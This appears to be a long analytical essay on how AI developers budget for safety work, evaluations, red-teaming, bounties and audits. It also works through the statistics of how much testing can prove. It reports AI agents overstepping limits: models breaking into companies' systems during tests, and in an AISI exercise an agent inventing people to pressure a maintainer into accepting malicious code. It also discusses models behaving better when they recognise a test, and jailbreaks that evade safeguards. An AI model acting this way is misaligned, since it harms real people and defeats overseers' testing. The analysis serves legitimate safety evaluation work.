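| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free use of Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| **Total** | **$2.33bn** | **$8.95bn** |

Safety evaluations and red-teaming probably belong in the third row, with the training of new models. Safety work would have cost about $90m in the first half of 2026 if it used 1% of all computing power, and $1.8bn if it used 20%. Either amount would fit within the $5.93bn, and a shareholder could not tell which was closer to the actual cost. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

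Other developers' accounts do not show safety spending separately either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, broke down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Epoch's categories are computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, so safety work is spread across several of them. Z.ai, for example, spent $312m in the first half of 2025, including $183m on computing power for research and $72m on staff.

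Outsiders have trouble estimating even developers' total spending. Epoch used press reports to put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7bn. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) later reported a figure of $12.65bn from a confidential draft of the prospectus, so Epoch's estimate was nearly a quarter too low. An estimate of one part of that total that isn't listed separately would probably be much less accurate.

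Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean 5% or 50%. Anthropic's prospectus puts less emphasis on this than his essays do. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in a blog post, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company is playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, who may see such costs as a reason not to buy shares.

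Cash is unlikely to limit the safety budget. Anthropic had $131bn on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, but its customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. A safety team there competes mainly for chips and experienced staff.

### Counting papers and people

Without a spending figure, outsiders have counted other things, such as publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A Gemini model used the titles to estimate the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time. Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly.

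The author lists several faults in the method. DeepMind's index of papers is a different kind of record from a company blog, and OpenAI seems to set a higher standard for blog posts than Anthropic does. Anthropic's safety share may also have fallen only because its product teams began to publish more. If a company goes from 10 safety posts out of 20 to 15 out of 50, its safety share drops from 50% to 30%, even though it publishes more safety posts.

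The count's biggest fault, as the author acknowledges, is that it weights every publication equally, when one blog post might report a weekend's work and another a test that used millions of dollars of computing power. Red-teaming of an unreleased model may never lead to a publication. The count is therefore some evidence of what companies want to talk about, but very weak evidence of their budgets.

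Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, looked at staff instead, and concluded in March, from what she calls a rough estimate, that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats perhaps 400 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $200m, a small sum compared with Anthropic's computing bill alone.

A count of safety staff leaves out the computing power they use. It also depends on who is included. An engineer who spends half the week on a filter for dangerous requests and half on making the model faster could count as one person, half a person or nobody.

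### Where the 20% and the third come from

The best-known promise about a safety budget is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over four years. Aligning superintelligence means ensuring that AI far more capable than people behaves as intended. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the pledge as a commitment that predates the current proposals to slow AI development.

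If a developer pledges a share of the computing power it has "to date", the pledge becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. A developer that has 100 units, pledges 20 and then grows to 1,000 has pledged 2% of its new total. The phrase "over four years" is ambiguous, because the developer could run the 20 units continuously for four years or spread one year's use of them over the four.

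Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on the problem, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. His complaint suggests that the team received less than it expected, though it does not prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. That summer Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This version is no longer limited to the computing power of 2023, but it also covers a wider range of safety work, so a filter that stops a chatbot from swearing could now count towards it. To check either version, an outsider would need to see how OpenAI used its chips.

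Gan also cites Bengio and co-authors, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For the example firm, a third is $5bn a year, about 56 times the $90m that the Gordon–Loeb formula gives when the firm counts everyone's losses.

Both the fifth and the third look like judgments about how seriously developers should take safety, not results of a calculation. The example firm's formula can be used to find what would justify them. A budget of $5bn is best only if the expected loss to everyone is about $2.5tn a year. With a 2% chance of an incident, the incident would have to cost $125tn, roughly the world's annual output. The expected loss would be the same if each life were valued at $10m and the firm's models had a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,400 of killing every American.

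Spending a third of R&D on safety is reasonable for someone who considers extinction a serious possibility, but far too much if the worst case they expect is 3,000 deaths. The formula is also a poor guide at this scale, because nobody knows whether the five-billionth dollar would reduce the risk.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

Developers gave more detail about safety spending after a series of incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six between July and September 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face and disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Anthropic found three such cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs.

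In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead and covers only the riskiest work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

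The size of that budget depends on how much work the monitoring covers. Suppose the example firm spends $11bn a year on computing, the same 55% of revenue as Anthropic. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers, monitoring a tenth of the firm's work would cost an extra $220m a year, or 2% of its computing bill, and monitoring everything would cost $2.2bn. The 20% surcharge applies only to monitored work, so it is little help in judging whether OpenAI met its earlier pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety.

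Anthropic announced its own changes on 30 November in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company delayed its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. It is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

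Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities before using it to help develop more powerful ones. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that the company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

### Whether a method or an incident set the amounts

According to Constantin, OpenAI made its changes because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the results of internal tests on 7 August. Astra did so well in those tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore acting partly on a rule it had written in advance. The threshold required stronger safeguards but did not set an amount, and the 20% is what the monitoring takes to run.

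Anthropic denies that an incident prompted its delay, but the timing suggests that the summer's events mattered. In September he had written that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to slow down. Both accounts may be true, because a company can raise its standards after a series of incidents without responding to any one of them.

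The six weeks seem to be how long Anthropic expected the work to take. According to IANS, Amodei promised to hold off for longer if the company has not made enough progress by January. This resembles a fixed limit on risk, since the company would wait until it met its own standard. Neither developer appears to have compared the cost with an expected loss or with what its peers spend. On this evidence, the two companies spent more in response to incidents and alarming test results, and the amount depended on the work their staff thought necessary.

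People who accept this way of setting a budget can still disagree widely about its size. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. They disagree about how quickly safety work succeeds, which is also the least certain input in the Gordon–Loeb formula.

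Outsiders also have to trust the company about the delay itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

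### Why the total is hard to define

Even with full access to a developer's accounts, an auditor would struggle to calculate its safety budget, because much safety work also improves the product. A customer who asks an AI agent to tidy a database wants it to follow instructions and report honestly what it deleted, and researchers who worry about losing control of AI want the same behaviour. Anthropic's restricted clusters make it harder for criminals to steal and misuse a model, and they also protect trade secrets.

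The next table shows how much the definition of safety spending affects the total. It adds protection against theft and training in reliable behaviour to the example firm's three earlier measures. The costs are invented, and the firm's activities are the same in every row.

| What the firm counts as safety | Total | Compared with its $15bn of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for dangerous abilities, $30m | $30m | 0.2% |
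| Also monitoring customers' use, $40m | $70m | 0.5% |
| Also delaying releases for red-teaming, $150m | $220m | 1.5% |
| Also protecting models and secrets from theft, $180m | $400m | 2.7% |
| Also training models to follow instructions reliably, $600m | $1bn | 6.7% |

The firm could report a safety budget 33 times larger by relabelling existing spending, and a rule requiring a fixed share for safety would give it a strong reason to do so. Inspectors could catch some relabelling, since cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day rule already depends on this distinction because it exempts safety work, and techtrenches.dev points out that the company itself decides what qualifies.

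An auditor might count only work that the firm would not have done for commercial reasons. That would fit the purpose of a budget for external harm, but the auditor would have to know what managers would have chosen if they had cared only about profit, which the managers themselves may not know.

When Anthropic moves an engineer from training models to securing them, its safety budget grows but its total spending doesn't, because it pays the same salary. The accounts probably still record that salary as research and development. Anthropic gives up the work the engineer would have done on training.

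Using computing power for safety can cost a developer much more in lost sales than the price of the chips. Anthropic took in $16.3bn in half a year and spent $2.4bn on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. If it moved $100m of that computing power to safety while demand exceeded supply, it could lose up to about $680m of sales. The loss would probably be smaller, because a sensible company would turn away its least profitable customers first.

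Delay is the hardest cost to measure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, 45% higher than in the second. If revenue kept growing at that rate and a six-week delay postponed all of that growth by six weeks, each later quarter would bring in about 16% less, a loss of about $2.7bn in a quarter that would otherwise have brought in $16.8bn. The loss could be close to zero if customers were content with the existing models.

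Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to techtrenches.dev. The rise is only weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to cause a heavy loss, because a change to several share indexes was forcing funds to buy the stock that day.

A longer postponement probably cost more. According to the same blog, Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The safety budget should include such a cost, but any figure would rest on a guess about what rivals and customers would have done.

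### Who should give up the computing power

Gan's model, from November 2026, avoids some of these problems by measuring the safety budget in computing power and valuing it by what customers lose. A developer can use its chips to serve customers, do capability research to build stronger models, or do safety research to make those models less likely to cause harm. In the starting case, which Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

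The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating a programmer's work to outperforming the best human experts at everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer's total computing power doubles every six months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Its chance per month, called the hazard, rises as AI models become more capable. Some of the risk builds up each month that an AI model exists, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later hazard.

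A regulator might want to raise the safety share from 5% to 15% for the whole period. The table shows what happens if the extra ten percentage points come entirely from one source.

| Who gives up the ten points | Capability research | Customers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50% | 35% | Customers lose about 12% of their services |
| Capability research | 40% | 45% | The developer finishes about 1.3 months late |

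Both effects follow from square roots. In the model, customers' services grow with the square root of their computing power, and √(35/45) is 0.88. The pace of research is:

pace = productivity of the current model × √(research share × total computing power)

A cut from 50% to 40% multiplies the pace by √(40/50), or 0.89. Continued growth in total computing power offsets part of the slowdown, so the developer finishes after 19.3 months.

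The regulator then has to compare a 12% loss of services with a delay of 1.3 months. Gan's answer depends on what happens to the chips once the developer no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all of them, their share rises from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay postpones that rise, so it is better to take the safety computing from customers now. If customers cannot use the chips, their share stays at 45%, delay does them little harm, and some of the safety computing should come from capability research as well.

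The two answers switch when customers' later share is 63.5%. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to each case. It calls the company's computing power a "fungible pool" but also warns that the company could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The effect of taking computing from customers or from capability research also depends on the starting split between them. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2026 goes on something other than paying customers. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than 64% of computing, taking some from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers can later use every chip. Losing ten percentage points would cut customers' services by about 21% if they started with 27% of computing, but would slow a research programme that started with 73% by only 7%.

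However, the 73% includes free use of Claude and an amount of safety work that the accounts don't show. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use take at least 66%. If more than two or three percentage points of that were safety work, capability research might be below 64%, which could change the conclusion about who should pay.

Gan's main result concerns the chance of catastrophe, which is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. The regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of their services, about 2.1 months' worth, and spends the most on safety early, when new knowledge protects the longest remaining period.

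| Assumed chance at full speed | Chance with the extra safety research | Total hazard before | Total hazard after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 14% | 0.29 | 0.15 |

In both cases the extra research removes about half of the hazard. The same proportional cut would reduce the example firm's 2% to about 1%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for, and the 25% is an alternative that Gan tried. Gan describes the results as conditional on such judgments, not as estimates of the real danger. The halving is also partly an assumption, because nobody has measured how much a unit of computing power improves safety.

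The choice between taking computing power from customers and taking it from capability research is more robust, since the 63.5% threshold is the same at both levels of risk. But the model can't determine how much a developer should spend on safety, because the 11.5% is an input and a larger figure changes the recommendation. If customers may lose 34.5% of their services, steady shares would leave them about 19% of the computing power and give safety about 31%, close to the third of R&D budgets that Bengio and co-authors want spent on safety. Taking still more from customers would then do so much harm that capability research is the better source, whatever customers could do with the chips later.

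Gan also finds some support for fixed shares like OpenAI's 20%. A regulator who commits to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who knows in advance, as long as safety research does not also speed up capability research. If it does, the share will cost customers more or less than the regulator planned, and it may be too high or too low.

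## What money spent on AI safety evaluation and red-teaming buys

In Gan's model, extra safety research always lowers the danger. Evaluations and red-teaming may not, because testing an AI model does not change it. A test reduces harm only if its result changes a decision, such as whether to repair the model, restrict who can use it or release it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the company fixes the problems it finds and checks that the fixes work.

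A developer can explicitly tie an evaluation to a decision. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation of whether the model behaves as intended, which could block the model before staff began using it.

### A free test that loses money

Suppose the example firm's 2% is the chance that a new release has a flaw that will cause the $50bn incident, rather than the yearly chance of an incident, as in earlier sections. Before each release, the firm runs a test that finds the flaw 60% of the time if it is present, and repairs then remove 90% of the harm. The test also raises a false alarm for 10% of releases without the flaw. Every alarm, true or false, costs the firm $100m in delay.

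loss avoided for everyone = 2% × 60% × 90% × $50bn = $540m

loss avoided for the firm = 2% × 60% × 90% × $1bn = $10.8m

cost of delay = (2% × 60% + 98% × 10%) × $100m = $11m

The test is worth $529m per release when everyone's losses are counted, but a firm that counts only its own losses would be $200,000 worse off per release for running it, even if the test were free.

Only 10.9% of alarms indicate a real flaw, so most of the delay comes from false alarms. Making repairs after an alarm would save the firm an expected $98m but cost $100m in delay, so a manager who cares only about the firm's money would ignore the alarm. If the staff know this, they have little reason to run the test.

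The firm and outsiders would also want different improvements to the test.

| Test | Net gain to the firm per release | Net gain to everyone per release |
|---|---|---|
| As described | –$0.2m | $529m |
| False alarms cut from 10% to 5% | $4.7m | $534m |
| Detection raised from 60% to 90% | $4.6m | $798m |
| Perfect test | $16m | $898m |

Halving false alarms is worth slightly more to the firm than raising detection to 90%, but for everyone together, raising detection is worth about 55 times as much as halving false alarms. A firm that chose its own research on testing would therefore probably put too much of it into avoiding unnecessary delays.

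Anthropic faces a similar choice with its classifiers, the AI filters that block dangerous requests to its models. When it re-released Claude Fable 5 after a withdrawal, Anthropic explained that it had set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so the classifiers block more harmless requests but miss fewer harmful ones.

### The value of information

In economics, the value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with a test result rather than without one. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses two versions of it to decide how much companies should spend on trying out AI systems. The value of perfect information is what a flawless test would be worth, and so the most anyone should pay for any test. The value of sample information is what a particular, imperfect test is worth.

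For the example firm's release, perfect information is worth $898m to everyone and $16m to the firm. Its actual test is worth $529m to everyone but nothing to the firm, which does best by releasing the model whatever the result.

These figures assume that the firm can repair only a flaw that the test has found. Suppose it could instead remove 90% of the harm by adding the same filter to every release, at a cost of $100m each time. The filter would save everyone an expected $900m. Even after a clean test, the chance of a flaw would still be 0.9%, and the filter would save an expected $404m, which is still more than it costs. The firm should add the filter whatever the test finds, so the test would be worth nothing to anyone. Before paying for an evaluation, a developer should therefore ask what it would do after each possible result, and spend the money elsewhere if the answer is always the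 same.

### How many clean trials it takes

A test usually consists of many trials, each of which might be one harmful request or one long task for an AI agent. If the model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

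The price of a trial depends on what it involves. Anthropic paid $55,000 in rewards in a contest to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and 339 people held more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That comes to about 18 cents a chat, before staff and computing costs. By contrast, Epoch AI allowed up to $300 for each attempt at a hard mathematical problem, according to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

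| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Cost at 18 cents a trial | Cost at $300 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $54 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $540 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5,400 | $9m |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $540,000 | $900m |

Even the last row is affordable for short chats, but for long tasks it would cost $900m, more than a perfect test of the example firm's release would be worth. Yet a developer probably needs the evidence most for agents that work for hours with access to real computers.

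A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. If customers ran 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean ten failures a day.

### Ten bad runs out of 122

A small number of trials can miss even a common problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

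Ten bad runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the exercise five times would have seen no bad runs about 65% of the time (0.918^5), and would have needed about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The rate of bad runs also differed by model. Nine of the bad runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times. A test of only five runs would have missed the behaviour 31% of the time with Mythos 5 and 87% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no bad runs, but AISI ran them only 44 times in total, or about nine times each. After nine clean runs, the 95% upper bound on a model's rate is still 28%, which is higher than Mythos 5's rate of 21%, so these results are weak evidence that any one of those models is safer than Mythos 5.

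These percentages are calculated as if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

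The count also depends on how carefully evaluators examine the runs. AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs. An evaluator who recorded only whether each agent had solved the exercise could have missed all ten. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, which will make each run more expensive.

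### The evidential ceiling

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer also needs to know how much a clean result should change its estimate of the risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget.

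Kaur compares a dangerous model, which fails with probability p on each trial, with an acceptable one, which fails with the smaller probability rp. Most of the examples set r at 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by:

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a dangerous model would comply with one request in 1,000, it would have about a 59% chance of refusing all 520, assuming its responses are independent. Someone who began with even odds that the model was dangerous would go from 50% to about 37% after a perfect score, assuming a safe model always refuses. If a dangerous model would comply with one request in 100, its chance of a perfect score would be about 0.5%, and the same person would end at about 0.5%. A perfect score is therefore stronger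 evidence of safety when a dangerous model would fail often.

How small the factor has to be depends on what is at stake. Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the factor is no larger than:

1 ÷ (loss ratio × starting odds)

The loss ratio is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. For the example firm, the starting odds that the model is dangerous are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. If the firm counts everyone's losses, the loss ratio is $50bn ÷ $100m, or 500, so the evaluation result must multiply those odds by 0.098 or less to justify release. If the firm counts only its own loss, the ratio is 10 and the limit is 4.9. Because that limit is above 1, the firm needs no evidence before releasing the model.

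To multiply the odds of danger by 0.098, the firm needs about 460 clean trials if a dangerous model fails once in 100 trials, 46,000 if it fails once in 10,000, and 4.6 million if it fails once in a million. Kaur assumes for illustration that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. After 100,000 clean trials, the odds of danger fall by less than half if the failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

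Kaur checked whether eight public sets of test questions meet these requirements. Seven are large enough to limit the chance of passing a model that fails once in 100 trials to 5%. None is large enough to do the same for a model that fails once in 1,000, because that requires about 3,000 trials and the largest set has 2,100. Kaur assumed these failure rates rather than measuring them, so the results show which claims a test of a given size could support, but not how dangerous any model is.

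Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials, this happens when the dangerous model's failure rate is above about 1 in 750. The claim is correct, but above about 1 in 375 a single failure is also evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would usually have failed more often. The rate must therefore be in the narrow range between the two for a clean result to outweigh a failure that points towards danger. Testers can nearly settle whether a model can do something at all by reproducing one failure, but not by running more clean trials.

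### When the trials are not what they seem

The formula treats every trial as independent, but many test sets contain families of similar requests, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how similar the responses within a family are. With families of 25 and ρ at 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

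Test requests also need to resemble what the model will face in use. Kaur compared the wording of two public test sets with that of 9,089 real user messages. Requests within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This comparison covers only ordinary users. The test sets may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

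Finally, a better test score indicates a safer model only if the model has learned to avoid the harm and not just particular phrasings. Published attacks have bypassed safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense or translating it into another language. A developer that trains its model on a public test set can therefore improve the score without making the model much safer.

### Skilled testers and repeated prompts

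Experts who adapt their approach to the model's replies can find more problems than a fixed list of requests can. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each building on the last reply, as one trial. Repeating the trial independently means starting again with a different person or random starting point, and using nothing from the previous attempt.

The value of a red-teaming campaign as evidence depends on how much its overall result differs between dangerous and acceptable models. If it raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that raises no alarm multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Getting the same reduction with fixed requests would take roughly 4,400 trials if a dangerous model failed once in 1,000. If the campaign raised an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, the factor would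 be only 0.67. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is good, unless the testers also report how often the same attacks succeed against acceptable models.

The example firm's test is such a campaign. It detects a flaw 60% of the time when one exists and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when none does. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and lowers its probability from 2% to 0.9%. Three independent campaigns, all clean, would multiply the odds by about 0.088, which meets the factor of 0.098 needed when everyone's losses are counted.

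The firm needs evidence for the 60% detection rate. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report how often their tests catch them. The example firm could plant flaws in 20 copies of an old model without telling the testers which flaws to look for. If the testers found 12, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% range from 36% to 81%. Even at 36%, the test would be worth more than $300m to everyone, so the firm would not need a more precise estimate before deciding to run it.

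### A larger budget finds more

The result of a capability test also depends on how much the tester lets the model spend. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

Epoch then tried the same model again with larger budgets and different software around it. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems. It had solved the original two every time, but each successful attempt at the other three cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped those attempts. Even with enough money, the model failed two of three attempts at two of these problems and two of four at the third. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over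 $220,000.

The model solved two of the 68 problems in a $20,000 evaluation and five when Epoch spent eleven times as much. If the problems had been dangerous tasks, the cheaper evaluation would have missed three that the model could do. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, because Epoch also varied the setup and the number of attempts. But someone trying to misuse a model can also vary the setup, and a criminal group or a government may be willing to spend much more than $300 per task.

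An evaluation can also miss an ability because of the answer format it requires. Epoch accepted only proofs written in Lean, a language that computers can check. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could have found the right approach and still failed this test because its budget ran out before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

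The results of capability tests can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. A developer that assesses in September what a model's rivals or users could achieve may need to test again by November.

### Models that recognise tests and attackers who adapt

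A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the example firm's flawed model recognises half of the tests that would have caught it and behaves well in those. The detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the test's value to everyone falls from $529m to $260m. The firm would not notice, because a flawed model that behaves well during testing gives the same clean result as a sound one.

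Running more trials of the same kind doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. If it recognises every trial by the same clue, 3 million clean results show only that it behaves well when it sees that clue. Planting known flaws as a positive control can also mislead, because the test may find them every time and still miss a real one. The firm will then overrate its test.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous to run. AISI gave the agents in its exercise internet access because a human attacker would have had it, and this allowed them to reach real people. Even then, AISI could not be certain when an agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

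Attackers cause a different problem, because they choose their requests instead of drawing them at random. Suppose one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards. A developer that tried 100,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing it. But once an attacker finds the prompt and publishes it, anyone can use it, and the safeguards will fail almost every time they do. The average failure rate across ordinary requests doesn't measure this danger.

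In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, users got round the restrictions meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). This shows that a developer needs to keep some of its testing budget for after launch. Testing before the release may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other weaknesses it removed.

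To decide which jailbreaks to fix first, developers need to know how serious each one is, and a count is little help with that. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which each step is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that only repeats what public tools can already do scores zero. Paying testers by the number of jailbreaks they find would encourage them to look for ones that score zero.

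### What tests, bounties and audits cost

A bounty programme pays outsiders only for what they find. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got a model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, or $10,000 for doing it with several prompts. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (July 2026) doubled the main reward to $50,000.

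Bounties are cheap because most participants earn nothing. In the Anthropic contest, four teams shared the $55,000, an average of about $160 for each of the 339 participants. An unclaimed reward is hard to interpret because it may mean that a jailbreak would take more than $50,000 of work to find, or that few capable people applied. Someone who expects to earn more from a crime also has little reason to claim the reward.

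An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance and give rough prices for them, "with very high uncertainty". Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, so they know the work but would benefit from more demand for it.

| What the money buys | Price | What it can miss |
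|---|---|---|
| Reward for one universal jailbreak | $15,000 to $50,000 | Anything that participants do not look for or do not report |
| One model's single attempts at 68 hard problems | About $20,000 | Abilities that need more money or more attempts |
| Repeated attempts at the same problems | Over $220,000 | Abilities that need still more |
| Limited audit, a few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
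| Moderate audit, several months | $1m or more | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| High or very high assurance, continuous | Several million dollars a year | At the high level, very sophisticated deception; at the very high level, unknown methods of evasion |

In a limited audit, the auditors use the model from outside, run their own tests and take much of what the company tells them on trust. In a moderate audit, they also repeat some of the company's evaluations, interview staff and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These checks can expose a company that reported only its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited audit as a minimum for advanced AI and the moderate audit as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered continuous audits very difficult at the high level and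 not yet possible at the very high level.

These prices are small compared with the harm at stake in the example. Each extra percentage point of detection is worth about $9m to everyone combined, so a $1m audit would pay for itself if it raised detection from 60% to 60.2%. A percentage point is worth only $160,000 to the firm, so the same audit would have to raise detection by more than six points to pay for itself.

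The fee may also be the smallest part of the cost. If a limited audit delayed the example firm's launch by three weeks, it would defer about $115m of sales, roughly 200 times the highest fee in that range. The firm could avoid most of that delay by giving the auditors access while it prepared the launch. The auditors would then have to check that their findings still held after later changes to the model.

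### When to stop testing

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, like Epoch's $300 an attempt. For another set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem, each limited to a million tokens (the fragments of text a model produces). A fixed budget makes models comparable and prevents a developer from stopping as soon as it likes the result. But a limit that works for comparing models may be far too low for deciding whether one is safe to release.

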